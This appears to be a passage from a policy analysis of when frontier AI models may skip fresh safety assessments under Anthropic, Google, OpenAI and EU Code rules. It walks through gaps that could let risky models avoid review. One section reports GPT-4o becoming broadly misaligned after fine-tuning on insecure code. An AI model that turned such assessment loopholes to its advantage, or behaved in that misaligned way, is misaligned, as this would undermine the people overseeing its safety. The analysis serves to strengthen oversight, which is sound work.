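| Anthropic, 2026 | All models with publicly analysed risks | A judgement that a released model is "significantly more capable" | Three to six months |
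| Google, 2026 | The last fully assessed version | A material gain that could undermine the safety argument | None given in the rule |
| OpenAI | The model at its last report | A material change in capability, use or risk | A decision every six months |

Google applied the same reasoning in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic did so in its report on Claude Opus 4.1. Both reports relied partly on earlier results.

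### A specialist that is weak in general

Model B, the cyber specialist from the earlier example, is well below average in general capability but has the same cyber skill as Model A. If Model A were a safe reference model under the EU Code, Model B would pass the benchmark condition because none of its scores is higher than Model A's, even though its combination of scores is far outside the tested range.

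The rule is one-sided because a provider has to show that the new model is no more capable in any relevant respect, but not that the two models are close. This would be an advantage if risk always rose with capability, but weaker models can be easier to misuse. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, attackers succeeded more often against less capable targets. Model B might therefore give the same cyber help as Model A to many more people who should not receive it. The third condition covers this difference only if the provider knows about it.

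Anthropic's 2025 trigger could also miss Model B because effective compute combines results from several subjects, and with equal weights Model B's scores of −1.5 and 1.5 average to zero. The policy had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, although Anthropic had promised to keep assessing them. The 2026 rule for separate analyses refers to chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, so a gain in cyber skill alone might not count until the next Risk Report.

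Google tests for cyber capabilities before the first release of a frontier model, but a specialist with weak general abilities might not count as one. If it counted as a later version of an older model, it would look like a step backwards on the general benchmarks, and only the optional lighter tests would reveal its cyber skill. OpenAI's automated evaluations are the most likely to catch Model B because they measure each kind of risk separately. However, the framework covers only models that meet legal definitions based partly on training compute, and a small specialist could fall outside them.

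### A chain of small steps

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then releases three successors, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. The last has 27 times as much as the first. With a fourfold trigger, the result depends on which model the developer uses for comparison:

| Release | Effective compute | Assessed if compared with the previous release? | Assessed if compared with the last fully assessed model? |
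|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | yes | yes |
| Second | 3 | no (threefold) | no (threefold) |
| Third | 9 | no (threefold) | yes (ninefold) |
| Fourth | 27 | no (threefold) | no (threefold) |

If a developer compared each model only with the previous release, a series of small gains might never trigger another assessment. Anthropic avoided this in 2025 by measuring from the last fully assessed model and requiring a new assessment when a model reached four times its effective compute. Google's rule also measures from the last assessed model, but it sets no numerical threshold, so Google could still judge the accumulated gain immaterial each time.

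Anthropic's 2026 rule is weaker on this point. It applies only when a new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, and that analysis can be in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. If each system card contained a short analysis that relied on the previous one, every release could become the baseline for the next. The regular Risk Reports limit the length of such a chain because they cover all public models, regardless of how much each has improved. But the reports are three to six months apart, so a chain could still include several releases.

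The EU Code would probably stop a threefold step, which should raise some benchmark scores noticeably, but smaller gains could be allowed and add up. If a provider dismissed a gain of 3 percentage points as minor in each of five releases, the last model would score 15 points higher than the first. This could happen only if a model that qualified as similarly safe could then serve as the reference for another. The Code requires a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere describes exempt models as having skipped parts of it. Read strictly, this prevents a chain, but the Code doesn't explicitly rule one out.

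Chemists avoid the problem by requiring the source to have test results of its own. To predict the toxicity of substance C from substance B, an assessor needs measurements of B, not a value inferred from substance A. The AI Office could settle the matter by stating that a model that used the exemption for a risk can't be a reference for that risk.

### Equal scores after different training

Two models can have the same capability scores even though one has learned to misbehave, as GPT-4o did after fine-tuning on insecure code. Most of the rules would not require a new assessment for such a model, because they are based on gains in capability.

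Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, effective compute would be unchanged, so only the six-month limit or a decision by the responsible executive would prompt an assessment. Anthropic designed that assessment to detect dangerous capabilities, though, and tested its models' alignment separately. The 2026 trigger for public releases also depends on capability, but the trigger for internal models is an increase in risk, which worse behaviour alone could cause. It would make sense to use the risk trigger for public releases too, since they could affect many more people.

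Google's rule has the same gap, since it requires a new assessment of a later version only if that version is materially more capable. Google considers a version's origin, but as a clue to whether its capabilities have changed. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it has reason to believe a model's risk profile has changed, and a change in training could count as such a reason.

The EU Code is the best of these rules on this point. It lists propensities and safeguards among the differences to consider, and it requires the provider's report to describe how the model's training differs from that of the provider's other models. Its weakness is that it covers only "known" differences. The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o did not set out to make it broadly misaligned, and a provider in their position could honestly have reported that it knew of no relevant difference. A short set of behavioural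 tests on both the earlier and the new model, with a limit on how much worse the new one may do, would make the condition depend less on what the provider already suspects.

### Whether the savings are worth it

The argument for reuse is strongest where full assessments are slow. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most combinations of risk and evaluation method. A developer that updated a model every month would have to evaluate it almost continuously, and would learn little from repeating tests on versions that had barely changed. Anthropic's experience supports this concern. It explains in the changelog to its current policy that the three-month evaluation interval led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods.

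Qualified outside evaluators are also so scarce that the Code has a provision for companies that search for one and fail. If those evaluators spend less time on minor updates, they can spend more on frontier models, where old evidence is least useful. Exemptions may encourage developers to release models in smaller steps that are easier to compare.

The main objection is that the developer judges whether a change is "material", a gain "minor" or a risk "reasonably foreseeable", and the developer usually wants to release the model. A numerical trigger only partly helps, since outsiders could not have calculated Anthropic's effective compute. But the company's own staff could at least have pointed out that a figure of five was above a limit of four, whereas nobody can show in the same way that a model is "significantly" more capable.

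Outside review only partly answers this objection. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. It must have outside reviewers examine the reasoning in a Risk Report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The second is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives the provider's justification and can question it, which is closer to ECHA's role.

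Another objection is that the Code accepts some reference models because they predate it. A model released in June 2025 may never have had the kind of assessment the Code now requires. It still qualifies unless the provider has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and a provider that tested the model lightly will have fewer such grounds than one that tested it well. A new model with the same weaknesses could then count as similarly safe.

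Accepting the older models is practical because public use has produced a record of incidents, or of their absence, and retesting models that companies will soon retire would be a poor use of evaluators' time. The concession also matters less each year for frontier models, because a new model can't score materially higher than its reference. But an older model's record reflects the tools, users and attackers of its time. As attackers gain access to stronger models, a new release with mid-2025 safeguards may be easier to misuse than its reference model was during the period its record covers. Setting a fixed end date for these references, or requiring that they be retested against current attacks, would remove most of the problem.

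None of the rules includes a way to measure how often it is wrong. The AI Office could arrange full assessments of a random sample of exempt models, including the outside tests their providers skipped, and compare the results with those of the reference models. If ten such checks found no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. But the checks would provide direct evidence about the exemption, and any failures would show which of its conditions to tighten.
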